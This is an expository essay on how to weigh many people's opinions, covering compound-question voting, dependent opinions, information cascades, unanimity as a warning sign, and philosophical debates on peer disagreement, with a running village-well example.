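So far, the villagers have judged a single claim. Many conclusions depend on several claims, so a person can misjudge one of them and still reach the right conclusion. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) study how this affects majority voting in *Democratic answers to complex questions*. A shorter version, *Democracy and Argument*, uses the example of a university that should give a lecturer a permanent post only if the lecturer is good at both teaching and research.

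Suppose the village should pay for a new well only if the old well and the nearby stream are both unsafe. Each villager judges whether each source is unsafe, is right about each 70% of the time, and votes for a new well only if both seem unsafe. Suppose also that being right about one source makes a villager no more likely to be right about the other.

If only the well is unsafe, the correct verdict is no. A villager can reach it in three ways:

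- by being right about both claims, with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49;
- by being right about the stream and wrong about the well, with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21;
- by being wrong about both, with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

79% of villagers reach the right verdict, but only 49% get both claims right, so nearly four in ten of those who vote correctly are wrong about at least one claim. If both the well and the stream are safe, 91% vote correctly, because a villager has to be wrong about both to vote for a new well.

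When both are unsafe, the correct verdict is yes, and a villager who is wrong about either claim will vote incorrectly. Only 49% are right about both. Because this is just below half, a larger village is more likely to reach the wrong verdict, by Condorcet's theorem. A majority votes for the new well about 42% of the time among 101 villagers, 26% among 1,001, and 2% among 10,001. Yet if the village votes on the two claims separately, even 101 villagers will almost certainly get both right, because each villager is right about each claim 70% of the time.

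A group whose members are fairly good at judging each part of a question can therefore be very unreliable when it votes on the whole question. The vote count can still be informative. Suppose 45 of the 101 villagers vote for the new well. The proposal fails, but the count is strong evidence that the village needs the well, because we would expect only 21% of villagers to vote yes if just one of the sources were unsafe, and 9% if neither were.

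Bovens and Rabinowicz show that voting on the separate claims is always better than voting on the conclusion for reaching the right verdict without any mistakes on the way. It is usually better for reaching the right verdict by any route, but it can be worse when there are few voters, they are not very accurate, and the claims are seldom true. Suppose three villagers are each right 60% of the time and each claim is true in one case in five. They reach the right verdict about 88% of the time by voting on the conclusion, and 82% by voting on the claims.

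Both claims are true together in only one case in 25, so this result is not good evidence that voting on the conclusion works. A village that refused every new well without checking the water would be right 96% of the time, and nobody could learn anything about the water from its refusals.

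## When many believers count as few

Condorcet's theorem and the margin rule assume that opinions are independent, but many villagers probably learned about the well from one another.

Barnett illustrates the problem with a logic exam. A student who can't solve a yes-or-no question looks at the papers of three friends, Anna, Beth and Chad, who are equally good at logic. Anna has answered no, while Beth and Chad have answered yes. The two-to-one majority seems a good reason to answer yes. But if the student saw Chad copy his answer from Beth, those two answers should count as one, which leaves one yes against one no.

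### Followers who copy and followers who check

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, because they are right and wrong about the same things. Someone who gave weight to every reliable opinion would therefore count them all. Goldman uses likelihood ratios to show why this is a mistake. When a leader and a follower believe the same claim, the ratio for their two opinions together is

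leader's ratio × (chance that the follower agrees if the leader is right ÷ chance that the follower agrees if the leader is wrong)

A blind follower is certain to agree whether the leader's belief is true or false, so the second part is 1 divided by 1 and the follower adds no evidence. The same is true of a follower who accepts 80% of the leader's true beliefs and 80% of the false ones. Goldman applies this to rumours. Hearing a rumour from a fourth neighbour is no reason to be more confident of it if all four merely passed it on.

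A follower's agreement does add evidence if the follower is more likely to agree with the leader's true beliefs than with the false ones. Goldman says this could happen if the second person reached the belief independently, like another eyewitness, or listened to the leader's reasons, looked for objections and found that the objections failed. He thinks we can't take this for granted even among experts who have never met, because people in the same field have often learned from the same third person.

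In a chapter of *The Epistemology of Disagreement* (2013), Jennifer Lackey objects that an opinion can depend on someone else's and still count as additional evidence. Chad may have considered whether Beth was good at logic before he copied her. The student isn't certain how good Beth is, so Chad's decision to trust her is some evidence that her answer is right. Lackey agrees that a mindless copy is worthless as evidence, but only because someone who would copy anybody is irrational and so not Beth's equal as a judge. Coady also denies that Goldman's principle is true in general, in *When experts disagree*.

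Barnett replies that we should ask whether the student could have predicted Chad's answer from Beth's. If the student doesn't know what Chad thinks of Beth, the fact that he copied her is informative, since he might not have. If the student already knows that Chad has judged Beth reliable and will copy her, his answer adds no further evidence. The student would have just as much reason to trust Beth if Chad missed the exam, because the evidence is Chad's good opinion of her, which the student could learn without seeing his paper.

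Chad might also check Beth's work. Suppose Anna, Beth and Chad each answer five questions in six correctly when they work alone, and yes and no are equally likely at the start. Suppose also that when Chad checks an answer he copied from Beth, he corrects half of her mistakes and never changes a correct answer.

| How Chad gets his answer | Chance that yes is right when Beth and Chad both say yes | The same chance once Anna says no |
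|---|---|---|
| He copies Beth blindly | 83% | 50% |
| He copies Beth and checks | 91% | 67% |
| He works alone | 96% | 83% |

An opinion can be unpredictable and still add no evidence. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die. If it shows a six, he writes the opposite of Beth's answer; otherwise he copies her. The student can't be certain what Chad will write, and Chad is right more often than not. But someone who has seen Beth's answer can learn from Chad's only whether the die showed a six. Goldman's formula gives the correct result here, because Chad agrees with Beth five times in six whether she is right or wrong.

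Many of the villagers who fear the well may do so only because they trust an elder. If they have compared the elder's past warnings with what happened, their trust is some evidence that the elder is reliable. But if they all remember the same three warnings, one villager's account of those warnings would provide as much evidence as the whole group's trust.

### One judge against millions

Lackey thinks the irrationality of people who copy blindly explains why some agreement is worthless. Barnett answers with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. Dawn can tell the sex of a chicken from its head movements with 90% reliability. Millions of other people all judge by how the chicken struts, which is also 90% reliable. Nobody misapplies either method. A chicken walks past, Dawn judges it to be female, and the millions all judge it to be male.

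An onlooker who knows all this should think the two answers are equally likely. One method must be wrong about this chicken. Since the methods are equally reliable, the first alone is wrong about as many chickens as the second alone is, and the onlooker has no idea which kind this one is.

If Dawn had said nothing, the onlooker should have been 90% confident that the chicken was male. One person using the strut method would have been enough to justify that confidence. The millions of others add nothing, because once we know that they all use the method, we can predict all their answers from one. This is true even if they discovered it separately, on different continents.

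The example is unrealistic because people sometimes misapply methods. If they sometimes misread a chicken's strut, second and third opinions would help establish what result the method gives for this bird when applied correctly. But even a crowd could only make us certain what that result is, and it would still be wrong one time in ten.

The villagers could be in the same position as the millions. Suppose their parents taught them all that a spirit lives in any well whose water looks dark. Two hundred of them could look at the water separately, without discussing it, and all conclude that the well is dangerous. The residents would learn from this only that the water looks dark. They would still have to find out how often dark water is unsafe, and the number of people who noticed its colour wouldn't help with that.

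### Sharing evidence, training or an argument

People who have never copied each other may still be relying on the same evidence. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives the example of a person who thinks there is a 50% chance of a storm tomorrow and hears from two friends, Alex and Jessie, that one is coming. The friends have heard weather forecasts that are right 80% of the time, but they don't always report them correctly. Alex's report raises the chance of a storm to 68%. Jessie's report then raises it to 82% if she heard a different forecast, but only to 76% if she heard the same one as Alex.

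Jessie's report is still useful when the friends share a forecast, since Alex might have misheard it. But even a hundred friends reporting this forecast could only make the listener sure of what the forecaster said, so the chance of a storm could never rise above 80%. Pilditch and colleagues say that people tend to overlook this kind of repetition, though they seem to judge the effects of a shared background more accurately.

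A shared piece of evidence can also mislead every expert who examines it. *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth* (Lahno, 2014) discusses a blood test for prostate cancer that can also read high because of inflammation. Ten doctors who look at one patient's result can correct each other's misreadings, but none can tell from it whether the cause is cancer or inflammation. Lahno argues that even a majority of equally competent experts who judge separately need not be a good guide to the truth if they all use the same source.

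Everyone in the village might have heard about the same outbreak of illness thirty years ago. If two hundred people describe it, the residents can be confident that it happened. But spoiled food may have caused it, and two hundred people who know only that their neighbours fell ill can't rule that out any better than one person can.

Shared training has a less drastic effect. Barnett imagines a teacher who explains some topics clearly and others badly, so that students tend to get the same questions right and the same ones wrong. Suppose they answer 99% of questions correctly on the half of the course that was clear and 67% on the other half, or 83% overall. If two of them give the same answer to a yes-or-no question from an unknown part of the course, that answer is 93% likely to be right, compared with 96% if their mistakes were unrelated. If the teacher had taught them something false,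 the whole class might agree on it.

An argument can also spread through a group without anyone copying a conclusion. In another version of the exam story, Beth thinks of an argument for her answer and Chad finds it convincing. Anna has an argument for the opposite answer but hasn't tried it on anyone. Barnett thinks the value of Chad's agreement depends on whether Chad would have rejected a bad argument. His agreement gives Beth's side an advantage if he might well have disagreed with her, but the two sides are still equal if she is so charismatic that she would have persuaded him anyway.

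Suppose a preacher gives a sermon against the well that convinces 80% of the people who hear it, whether or not the water is bad. One convert's verdict then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so do the verdicts of 160 converts together. The unconvinced villagers provide no evidence either, since 20% would be unconvinced in both cases. This is true even if all of them listened carefully and made up their own minds, because their verdicts depend on the sermon and not on the water.

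The sermon might be evidence if the preacher gives it only in villages where people have fallen ill. But then the evidence is the preacher's choice of subject, which the residents could learn from a single member of the congregation.

### How many independent opinions a crowd is worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, people estimate a quantity and we take the average. Suppose they are all equally accurate, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *ρ*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Then the average of *n* estimates is as precise as the average of

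*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates.

If a thousand people estimate the depth of the well and the correlation between their errors is 0.1, their estimates provide as much evidence as those of 1,000/(1 + 999 × 0.1), or about ten, independent people. This happens even though a correlation of 0.1 is too weak to notice by comparing two people's guesses.

Suppose everyone estimates a depth using the same rope, which is shorter than they think, and each person also makes mistakes of their own. Averaging more estimates gradually cancels the personal mistakes, because some make the estimate too high and others too low. The error from the rope remains however many people take part, because everyone shares it.

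The first few people therefore each add much more evidence than later ones. With a correlation of 0.1, ten people are worth about 5.3 independent ones, a hundred are worth 9.2 and a thousand are worth 9.9. No number of people can be worth more than ten, because the limit is 1 divided by the correlation.

This formula is for averages, so the residents couldn't use it directly to count votes on whether the well is safe. It also assumes that every pair of people is equally correlated. A village is more likely to consist of several families whose members think alike and have less in common with their neighbours. In that case, asking one person from each of ten families would probably be more useful than asking ten people from one family.

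### Information cascades

Opinions can become dependent even when everyone has separate evidence and uses it sensibly. Suppose the villagers decide one after another, in public, whether to drink from the well. Each has a private clue, such as how a visiting cousin felt after drinking there, and the clue is right 70% of the time. At the start, the well is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each villager sees what the earlier ones chose but doesn't know their clues.

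The first villager follows her own clue. The second makes the same choice if his clue points the same way. If it points the other way, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can suppose he tosses a coin.

Now suppose the first two villagers avoided the well, but the third has a clue that it is safe. Her clue cancels out the first villager's. The second villager's choice is still some evidence that the well is unsafe, because he was more likely to avoid it if his own clue was bad. The third villager should therefore avoid the well despite her clue. The fourth can work out that she would have avoided it whatever her clue was, so he learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was in. He and everyone after him will avoid the well too. Economists call this an information cascade.

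If the well really is unsafe, the first two villagers can behave in three ways:

- Both avoid it. Either they both have correct clues, or the first does and the second is misled but wins the coin toss. The probability is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.595.
- Both drink from it, with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.195.
- They make different choices, with probability 0.21. Their choices then cancel out, and the third villager is in the same position as the first.

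A cascade will eventually start, and the chance that it is correct is 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195), or about 75%. This figure hardly depends on the size of the village, since a cascade will almost always have begun by the tenth person, and nobody's clue affects the outcome after that. If people with evenly balanced evidence always followed their own clue instead of tossing a coin, the figure would be about 84%. If 101 villagers voted in secret using only their own clues, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

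For the residents, seeing a whole village avoid the well would favour its being unsafe by a likelihood ratio of about 3, only slightly more than the 2.3 (0.7/0.3) from a single clue. Their credence that the well is safe would fall from 90% to 75%, whether the village had fifty people or five thousand.

Nobody in this story reasons badly. The third villager is right to ignore her clue, because she is more likely to choose correctly by following the others. But villagers who come later then can't learn from her clue. If she had avoided the well and also told them what happened to her cousin, the village would have had better evidence.

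A cascade can also be easy to break, because so little evidence supports it. A newcomer who has a clue that the well is safe, of a kind that is right 90% of the time, should drink from it even if a thousand people have avoided it.

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested this model in a laboratory and published the results in 1997. They used one urn with two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and another with two marked *b* and one marked *a*. A single ball drawn from either urn would suggest the correct urn two times in three. They chose an urn at random without showing which it was. Students took turns drawing a ball privately, putting it back and announcing which urn they thought it was, and they earned money if they were right. When the early guesses favoured one urn strongly enough to outweigh a private draw, later students usually went along with them, even if their own ball suggested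 the other urn. Some of these cascades settled on the wrong urn.

Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and added a version that rewarded people for conforming, as some real institutions do. They observed substantial cascades in that version too. It may be closer to village life, where someone who drinks from a feared well risks annoying the neighbours as well as falling ill.

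The students knew that a ball's color indicated the correct urn two times in three, and that everyone before them had drawn from the same urn. Villagers don't know how reliable each other's clues are and, unlike the students, they can talk to each other. So although the experiment shows that people can form cascades, we can't use it to estimate how many of a village's beliefs began that way.

### When unanimity is suspicious

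*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that a unanimous group can be less convincing than a divided one, contrary to what we would usually expect, if there is even a small chance that something has gone wrong for everyone at once.

They consider witnesses at an identity parade, where the police show each witness a suspect among several other people. From earlier experiments, they estimate that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They suppose that one parade in a hundred is biased, perhaps because the suspect is the only person who resembles the description. In a biased parade, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. They also assume that, before any witness chooses, the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent.

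If three witnesses all pick the suspect, the probability of guilt is about 94%. With a fourth it falls to 92%, and with ten it is only about 58%. It never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree. At a fair parade, ten witnesses would hardly ever all recognise even a guilty man, since each of them fails to do so nearly half the time. At a biased parade, all ten would pick the suspect about a third of the time. So although biased parades are rare, they produce most of the cases in which ten witnesses agree, and witnesses at a biased parade provide no evidence of guilt. Even if only one parade in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

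Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, which had 23 judges for ordinary capital cases, had to acquit a defendant if all the judges found him guilty. The reason given in the Talmud is that the court must postpone its sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. If the judges had been as fallible as the witnesses at the parade, 23 votes for guilt would have been scarcely better evidence than a coin toss.

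These results depend on how often witnesses err when the parade is unbiased. If each witness recognised a guilty suspect 99% of the time, we would expect ten of them to agree, and their agreement would be no reason to suspect the police. The effect also changes if the bias is correlated with guilt. Gunn and colleagues point out that if 80% of the suspects in biased parades were guilty, the probability of guilt would approach 80%, rather than 50%, as the number of witnesses grew.

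Suppose all 200 adults in the village say the well is unsafe. If each were right 52% of the time and they judged independently, the margin rule would multiply the odds that the well is unsafe by about nine million. But 200 independent people who are barely better than guessers would almost never all agree. So they must be much better judges than we supposed, or something must have influenced them all. A vote of 114 to 86 would fit the assumption of independence far better.

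This is a reason to look for the common influence, but not to dismiss the fear. The influence might have been a rule that anyone who doubts the spirit must leave the village, but it might also have been an outbreak of illness too severe for anyone to ignore.

### When dependence helps

Agreement between two people can be stronger evidence when their mistakes are related than when the mistakes are independent. Barnett imagines that Beth and Chad are each right five times in six but have different strengths, so they never make a mistake on the same question. If they agree, they must be right. If their mistakes were independent, they would sometimes both be wrong, and their agreement would be only 96% reliable. Real people rarely avoid each other's mistakes so completely, but a farmer who notices sick animals and a midwife who notices sick babies may be wrong about different wells, so the residents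 should take their agreement seriously.

Checking can also be better than starting again. If Chad corrected nine in ten of Beth's mistakes instead of half, an answer that survived his check would be 98% likely to be right, compared with the 96% they would achieve if he ignored her paper and solved the problem himself with his usual accuracy. Many people find it easier to spot a mistake in a proof than to write the proof.

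Repeating a test with the same instrument can sometimes be more informative than using a different one. Pilditch and colleagues discuss this result, which Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann derived for instruments of uncertain reliability. Suppose a kit that tests well water for arsenic has only a 20% chance of working. A working kit is always right, while a faulty one shows arsenic at random 20% of the time. If two unrelated kits both show arsenic, the odds that the well is unsafe rise about fivefold. If one kit shows it twice, they rise about sevenfold, because a faulty kit would seldom do that, so the kit is more likely to be working. If people already trust the kit, a second reading is more useful from a different one.

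### Tracing opinions through a village

The residents could in principle allow for all these connections if they knew how every opinion arose, but Pilditch and colleagues explain why this is difficult. The standard tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which things influence which, with a table of probabilities for each. It works well for Alex and Jessie. But if the listener hears only from Danny, who has talked to both, it should still matter whether Alex and Jessie heard the same forecast.

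To add Danny to the network, someone has to specify how likely he is to predict a storm after each combination of his friends' reports. Pilditch and colleagues give him a 70% chance if both predict one, 50% if they disagree and 30% if neither does. With these figures, Danny's prediction raises the listener's confidence from 50% to about 57%, whether or not his friends shared a forecast. They conclude that the network can't account for a shared forecast unless someone builds it into Danny's probabilities by hand.

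That conclusion is too strong, because the result depends on the figures they chose. If Danny predicted a storm only when both friends did, his prediction would raise the listener's confidence to 82% with separate forecasts and 76% with a shared one, just as if the listener had talked to Alex and Jessie. But they identify a real problem. The table describes what Danny does with what he hears, and a listener can't work that out from the network. He may have asked his friends where they got their information and allowed for the repetition, or counted one forecast twice.

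A village has many Dannys, and nobody has a record of who talked to whom. People also talk in both directions, which creates loops that a standard Bayesian network can't contain. Even with a complete record, the calculation would quickly become unmanageable as the number of people grew.

Pilditch and colleagues suggest a more practical remedy, passing on details. Someone who hears from Sue, Janice and Steve that "someone saw a bear" may think there were three sightings. If all three say that John saw a bear on Tuesday at ten in the evening, there was clearly only one. The residents could likewise ask villagers which families fell ill, and in which year. If forty people name the same two families and the same summer, the residents have one outbreak to investigate, but if they name a dozen families over twenty years, there may be much more evidence against the well than the story of the spirit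 suggests.

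## Whether a careful dissenter should move towards the majority

Before the laboratory analyses the water, the three residents have a clean test result and are 90% confident that the well is safe, but the rest of the village disagrees. If the village's fear has a likelihood ratio of one third, their confidence should fall to 75%. It can seem odd that people who have reasoned well should move towards the view of people who haven't, and philosophers disagree about when they should.

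### Ninety per cent against sixty

Suppose Mira and Tom each answer a yes-or-no question, and neither answer is more likely than the other at the start. Mira gets such questions right 90% of the time and Tom 60%, whichever answer is correct, and they work independently. Mira says yes and Tom says no, so exactly one of them is right:

- Mira is right and Tom is wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36;
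- Tom is right and Mira is wrong with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

The chance that Mira is right is therefore 0.36/0.42, or about 86%. If she stayed 90% confident whenever Tom disagreed with her, she would be overconfident, because she would be right in only 86% of those cases. Tom should switch to Mira's answer, since his own now has a 14% chance of being right.

If Tom were right 75% of the time, his disagreement would lower Mira's confidence to 75%, and if he were as good as she is, it would lower it to 50%. If he were right only half the time, she would stay at 90%. A poor reasoner's opinion counts for less, but it still counts unless it has no connection with the truth. Six people like Tom who independently disagreed with Mira would together outweigh her.

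Averaging the two opinions gives the wrong probability. Tom thinks there is a 40% chance that the answer is yes, and the average of that and Mira's 90% is 65%, which is much too low. Averaging is also wrong when people agree. If Tom had said yes, Mira should have become 93% confident, but the average of 90% and 60% is 75%.

The programmer Hal Finney gave an example of this. Two coins are tossed, and two people each see a different one and say how likely it is that both landed heads. Each sees a head and says 50%. Once they hear each other's answers, both can be certain that there are two heads, because anyone who had seen a tail would have said zero.

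### Conciliationism

Mira's adjustment is an example of conciliationism, the view that people should lower their confidence when a reliable source disagrees with them, even if they reasoned correctly. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defends a version called the equal weight view. In his example, you and a friend who is as good a judge of horse races as you are watch a close finish. You think Horse A won and she thinks Horse B did. Elga argues that you should now think each of you is equally likely to be right.

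Suppose instead that each time you and your friend disagreed, you could reasonably be 70% confident that you were right. After a long series of disagreements, you could conclude that your friend had made most of the mistakes and was therefore the worse judge, without checking the result of a single race. That would be absurd even if you really were the better judge, because comparing your answers with hers gives you no evidence that you are.

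Elga's general rule also covers people who are better or worse judges than you. Under this rule, your confidence in your answer should equal the chance you would have given yourself, before thinking about the question, of being right if the two of you came to disagree in these circumstances. For Mira, that chance is 86%. Christensen defends a similar approach, and both rely on a version of the Independence principle, the rule that you can't discount someone's judgment by using the reasoning they dispute.

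The circumstances can greatly change how confident you should be in your answer. If the day is very hot and your friend can't think in the heat, you may reasonably be 80% confident that she made the mistake. If you are splitting the bill after a modest dinner, and you calculate that each share is $28 while she gets $280, you can trust your own answer, because you would have expected to be right in any dispute where hers seemed ridiculous. But if yours seems just as ridiculous to her, and each of you has been wrong about half the time in past disputes like this, your confidence should return to 50%.

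Critics complain that conciliationism would leave people with no convictions about politics or philosophy, because intelligent, well-informed people disagree about nearly every important question in both. Elga replies that people seldom regard their opponents as equally good judges of such questions. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about whether humans have souls and whether doctors may let some dying infants go untreated. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too.

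It isn't clear that Ann can assume she is right about the related questions. Elga answers that if Ann set aside her views on all of them, she would have no definite opinion about Beth's reliability, so the equal weight view would not tell her what to do. This lets people keep their convictions, but it has a serious drawback. Those who disagree about the most can ignore each other, and Elga accepts that people will mostly defer to those who already think as they do. The villagers could use the same defence, since by their standards the residents have been wrong about every spirit in the district.

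### Keeping a belief because it is correct

Steadfast philosophers think that someone who judged the evidence correctly may keep a belief despite disagreement. Kelly defended a view of this kind in *The epistemic significance of disagreement* (2005). He argued that when two people draw different conclusions from the same evidence, the more reasonable one is typically the one whose conclusion the evidence supports. That person can keep their belief, and the other should change theirs. Elga calls this the right-reasons view.

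In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum defends it in another way. His main claim is that anyone who is mistaken about what rationality requires is, to that extent, irrational. Suppose a resident's evidence requires her to believe that the well is safe, but a colleague persuades her that it requires her to believe the opposite. If this mistake could be reasonable, she would still be required to believe that the well is safe, but it would be irrational for her to hold a belief that she thinks her evidence rules out. Titelbaum avoids this conflict by denying that the mistake could ever be reasonable, so a colleague's disagreement can't make it reasonable.

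*It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017) opposes this claim. People can be reasonable and wrong about any other subject, so it would be surprising if rationality were the exception. Titelbaum's claim also applies only to mistakes about rationality, so it doesn't cover residents who are wrong about how often the kit misses arsenic.

The right-reasons view is hard to apply because both people in a dispute usually think they have judged the evidence correctly. The view entitles only one of them to keep their opinion unchanged, and neither can tell which. Kelly himself came to think that even the one who has judged correctly should usually move somewhat towards the other's opinion. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, first published in 2010, he imagines a mathematician who works alone and proves a famous conjecture. The proof is sound and she is rightly almost certain of it. She shows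 it to one colleague after another, taking care that they don't influence each other, and they all say it contains a mistake. She would be unreasonable to remain almost certain. If the whole profession's verdict should lower her confidence, the first colleague's verdict should have lowered it a little.

### Counting both the evidence and the opinions

Kelly now holds what he calls the total evidence view, on which people should take account of both the original evidence and what others concluded from it. To show how this differs from the equal weight view, he imagines two people who study the same evidence, which supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. One arrives at 0.2, while the other misjudges the evidence and arrives at 0.8. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. Kelly finds it implausible that they should move equally far when only one of them made a mistake. He thinks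 both should end up somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5.

In another case, the evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but two people misjudge it, one arriving at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They follow the equal weight view and settle on 0.8. Kelly objects that two people can't make a bad conclusion reasonable just by sharing their opinions. He accepts that a large enough group can, if its members are generally reliable and all commit the same fallacy independently.

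How much the opinions matter therefore depends on how many there are and how strong the original evidence is. A sound proof is such strong evidence that one colleague's doubt should hardly reduce confidence in its conclusion. As more people give independent opinions, the original evidence matters less, until Kelly's view gives nearly the same answer as the equal weight view.

Kelly also compares a belief to litmus paper. We treat a forecaster's expectation of rain as evidence of rain because the two tend to occur together, and we treat red litmus paper as evidence of acid for the same reason. He asks why two people who disagree should count each other's beliefs as evidence but ignore evidence that, like the litmus paper, isn't a belief.

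A conciliationist can answer that the first person's 0.2 already takes the evidence into account, because it was her reading of that evidence. If she combines her verdict with the other person's and then adds the evidence again, she will count her own reading twice. She can consult the evidence only through her own judgment, which the disagreement gives her reason to doubt. Cohen (2013), in *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, calls Kelly's challenge ingenious but still thinks that equal weight, or something close to it, must be correct. A later paper, *More hope for conciliationism*, points out that people seem to ignore some of their evidence whether or not they change their minds.

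This answer seems right for someone who has to decide what to do. Kelly is surely correct that the first person understood the evidence better, and a teacher who knew this would give the two people different marks. But the first person can't follow the advice "Move less if you were right" without first deciding that she was right. If she and her equals all try to follow it, those who are wrong will move as little as those who are right.

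In all these cases, both people have the same evidence, but here the villagers haven't seen the test paper and the residents may not know who fell ill. Even on Kelly's 2005 view, the residents would have no excuse for ignoring a fear that might reflect something they haven't seen. The philosophers would disagree about what the residents should do if the villagers had looked at the same test paper and seen a different colour.

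When people have different evidence, Elga advises asking what the other person would think if they knew what you know. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain, but you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You should not adopt her 5%, but you can still use her judgment by asking what chance she would give if she knew about the seeding. Similarly, the residents should ask how much evidence the fear would provide about a well that had already passed the kit's test.

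### Following the majority by default

In *Philosophical Majoritarianism*, Finney (2007) goes further than Elga, arguing that on most questions the average opinion of humanity is a better guide to the truth than one's own judgment. People should therefore start from the majority's view and leave it only for very strong reasons. Finding their own opinion sound isn't a strong enough reason, because people are generally overconfident and everyone finds their own opinion sound.

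Finney imagines people's opinions spread in a bell curve, with the truth some way from the peak. Fewer than half of the people are closer to the truth than the average opinion is, however wrong that average is. If the average is wrong by half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the opinions are spread), about 34% of people are closer. If it is wrong by a whole standard deviation, 48% are.

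Several readers objected that opinions often don't form a bell curve. Suppose 60 villagers know that the well is 10 metres deep, while 40 repeat an old story that it is 20. The average is 14 metres, so most villagers would be less accurate if they adopted it. Finney could reply that the average is wrong by only 4 metres, the same as the villagers' average error. The average of any set of estimates is never further from the truth than the estimates themselves are on average, so a person picked at random loses no accuracy, on average, by switching to it.

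But the residents tested the water, so they were not picked at random. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued with Finney about this, thought the issue was whether keeping your own opinion is like taking a random group member's opinion. Finney would answer that nearly everyone thinks they are an exception.

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues for a more selective version. Lewis uses "epistemic modesty" to mean setting your credences by who believes what and how reliable they are, not by how convincing you find the arguments. He thinks you should follow your equals and superiors on a question rather than humanity as a whole, and give your own conviction no more weight than that of any one of your equals.

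In Lewis's main example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. They have told each other everything they know about a certain tree, and Adam is still 80% confident that it is an oak while Beatrice is only 40% confident. Oliver can't see the tree, but he knows all this. He has no reason to favour either of them, so Lewis thinks he should settle on 60%. Adam and Beatrice know everything about their reliability that Oliver knows, so they should settle on 60% too. Lewis admits that simple averaging isn't exactly the right rule, as Finney's coins show. His main point is that Adam's opinion doesn't become more reliable just because Adam is the one deciding.

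Someone who knows far less than the experts should give their own view almost no weight. Lewis compares them to someone who has a sundial but can see an atomic clock. After they read the clock, the sundial adds almost no information about the time.

Yudkowsky argues against modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), saying that modest people ignore information about themselves. He thinks that someone who has studied common errors in reasoning and practised avoiding them should take that into account when estimating their own reliability. In his view, modest people reduce this to "I think my way of reasoning is good", and point out that cranks think so too.

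He replies with an example about dreams. Suppose that people are dreaming a third of the times they think they are awake. If your only evidence were that you think you are awake, you would have to give a one in three chance that you are now asleep. But waking experience is different from dreaming, and you can use that difference as evidence even though a dreamer would fail to notice it.

The example shows that someone can be right to rely on a difference that other people wrongly claim for themselves, but not that good reasoners can tell they reason well as easily as people can tell they are awake. A reviewer of *Inadequate Equilibria* thought that Yudkowsky had legitimate complaints about how people misuse this sort of modesty, but that he went "a bit overboard".

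Yudkowsky does defer to some people. He once spent months writing a script for a lesson, although his colleague Anna Salamon had advised him to improvise the lesson and see what happened. The script failed, and because he had been confident that he was the better judge in such disputes, he became more hesitant to disagree with her. He adds that modesty would not have helped, because she was not a majority and outsiders would have considered him the greater expert. He advises thinking mostly about the question itself, thinking less about who is reliable, and keeping track of how often people turn out to be right.

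That advice is compatible with Mira's calculation. Lewis and Yudkowsky could both accept that an opinion should count according to its reliability. They differ mainly about how well people can judge their own reliability. Readers of Yudkowsky's argument also disagreed about what forecasting tournaments show. One pointed out that a careful average of many forecasts beats almost every individual, and another pointed out that some individuals beat the average participant year after year.

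### Whether modesty refutes itself

Most people don't accept Finney's view, so it seems he should follow the majority and reject it. Conciliationists have a similar problem, because many philosophers whom they regard as equals disagree with them.

Finney gives two replies. He says that people do follow the crowd in practice, especially when their survival depends on it. This is plausible, but people can copy their neighbours on bin day without accepting a general rule about belief. He also argues that he can trust his own judgment on this question because overconfidence is unlikely to lead anyone to recommend deferring to others. Yudkowsky objects that people have much better reasons than Finney's for rejecting the majority's belief in God. If Finney can explain away the majority's opinion about majoritarianism, other dissenters can do the same on other questions.

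Lewis proposes that people should be modest about everything except modesty. He admits this is inelegant, but points out that many theories run into trouble when applied to themselves. Littlejohn (2020) similarly suggests that if conciliationism is correct, it may be right to be dogmatic about it, however objectionable that seems.

Kelly's 2005 view did not have this problem. He thought that disagreement was not a good reason for doubt, so he did not doubt that claim just because others rejected it. The number of people who disagreed unsettled him, but he thought it would not if he were more rational. His position is consistent, but that is weak evidence for it, because someone whose rule is never to listen to anybody can be consistent in the same way.

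The objection shows that conciliationists can't be very confident in their view while so many of their equals reject it, but it doesn't show that the view is false or entitle the residents to go back to 90%. If they think the village's fear is as likely to justify lowering their credence to 75% as leaving it at 90%, they might reasonably settle on about 82%. Mira's 86% is safer still, because it follows from the two accuracies and the rules of probability, whatever philosophers think of conciliationism.

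### Whose opinions to count

Modest people also have to decide whom to defer to. Lewis discusses someone in the early 1940s who wonders whether a bomb could be vastly more powerful than any existing explosive. Most experts on explosives would have said no, while the physicists working on the atomic bomb would have said yes. To know which group to trust, this person would have to realise that the question was really about physics.

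Yudkowsky once asked a defender of modesty, the view that dissenters should move towards the majority, why he didn't believe in God, as most people do. The man answered, "Just no." Yudkowsky replied that if a modest person may reject the majority view about God, others may reject it on other questions. And if an atheist may count only the opinions of members of a scientific academy, a believer may count only those of priests.

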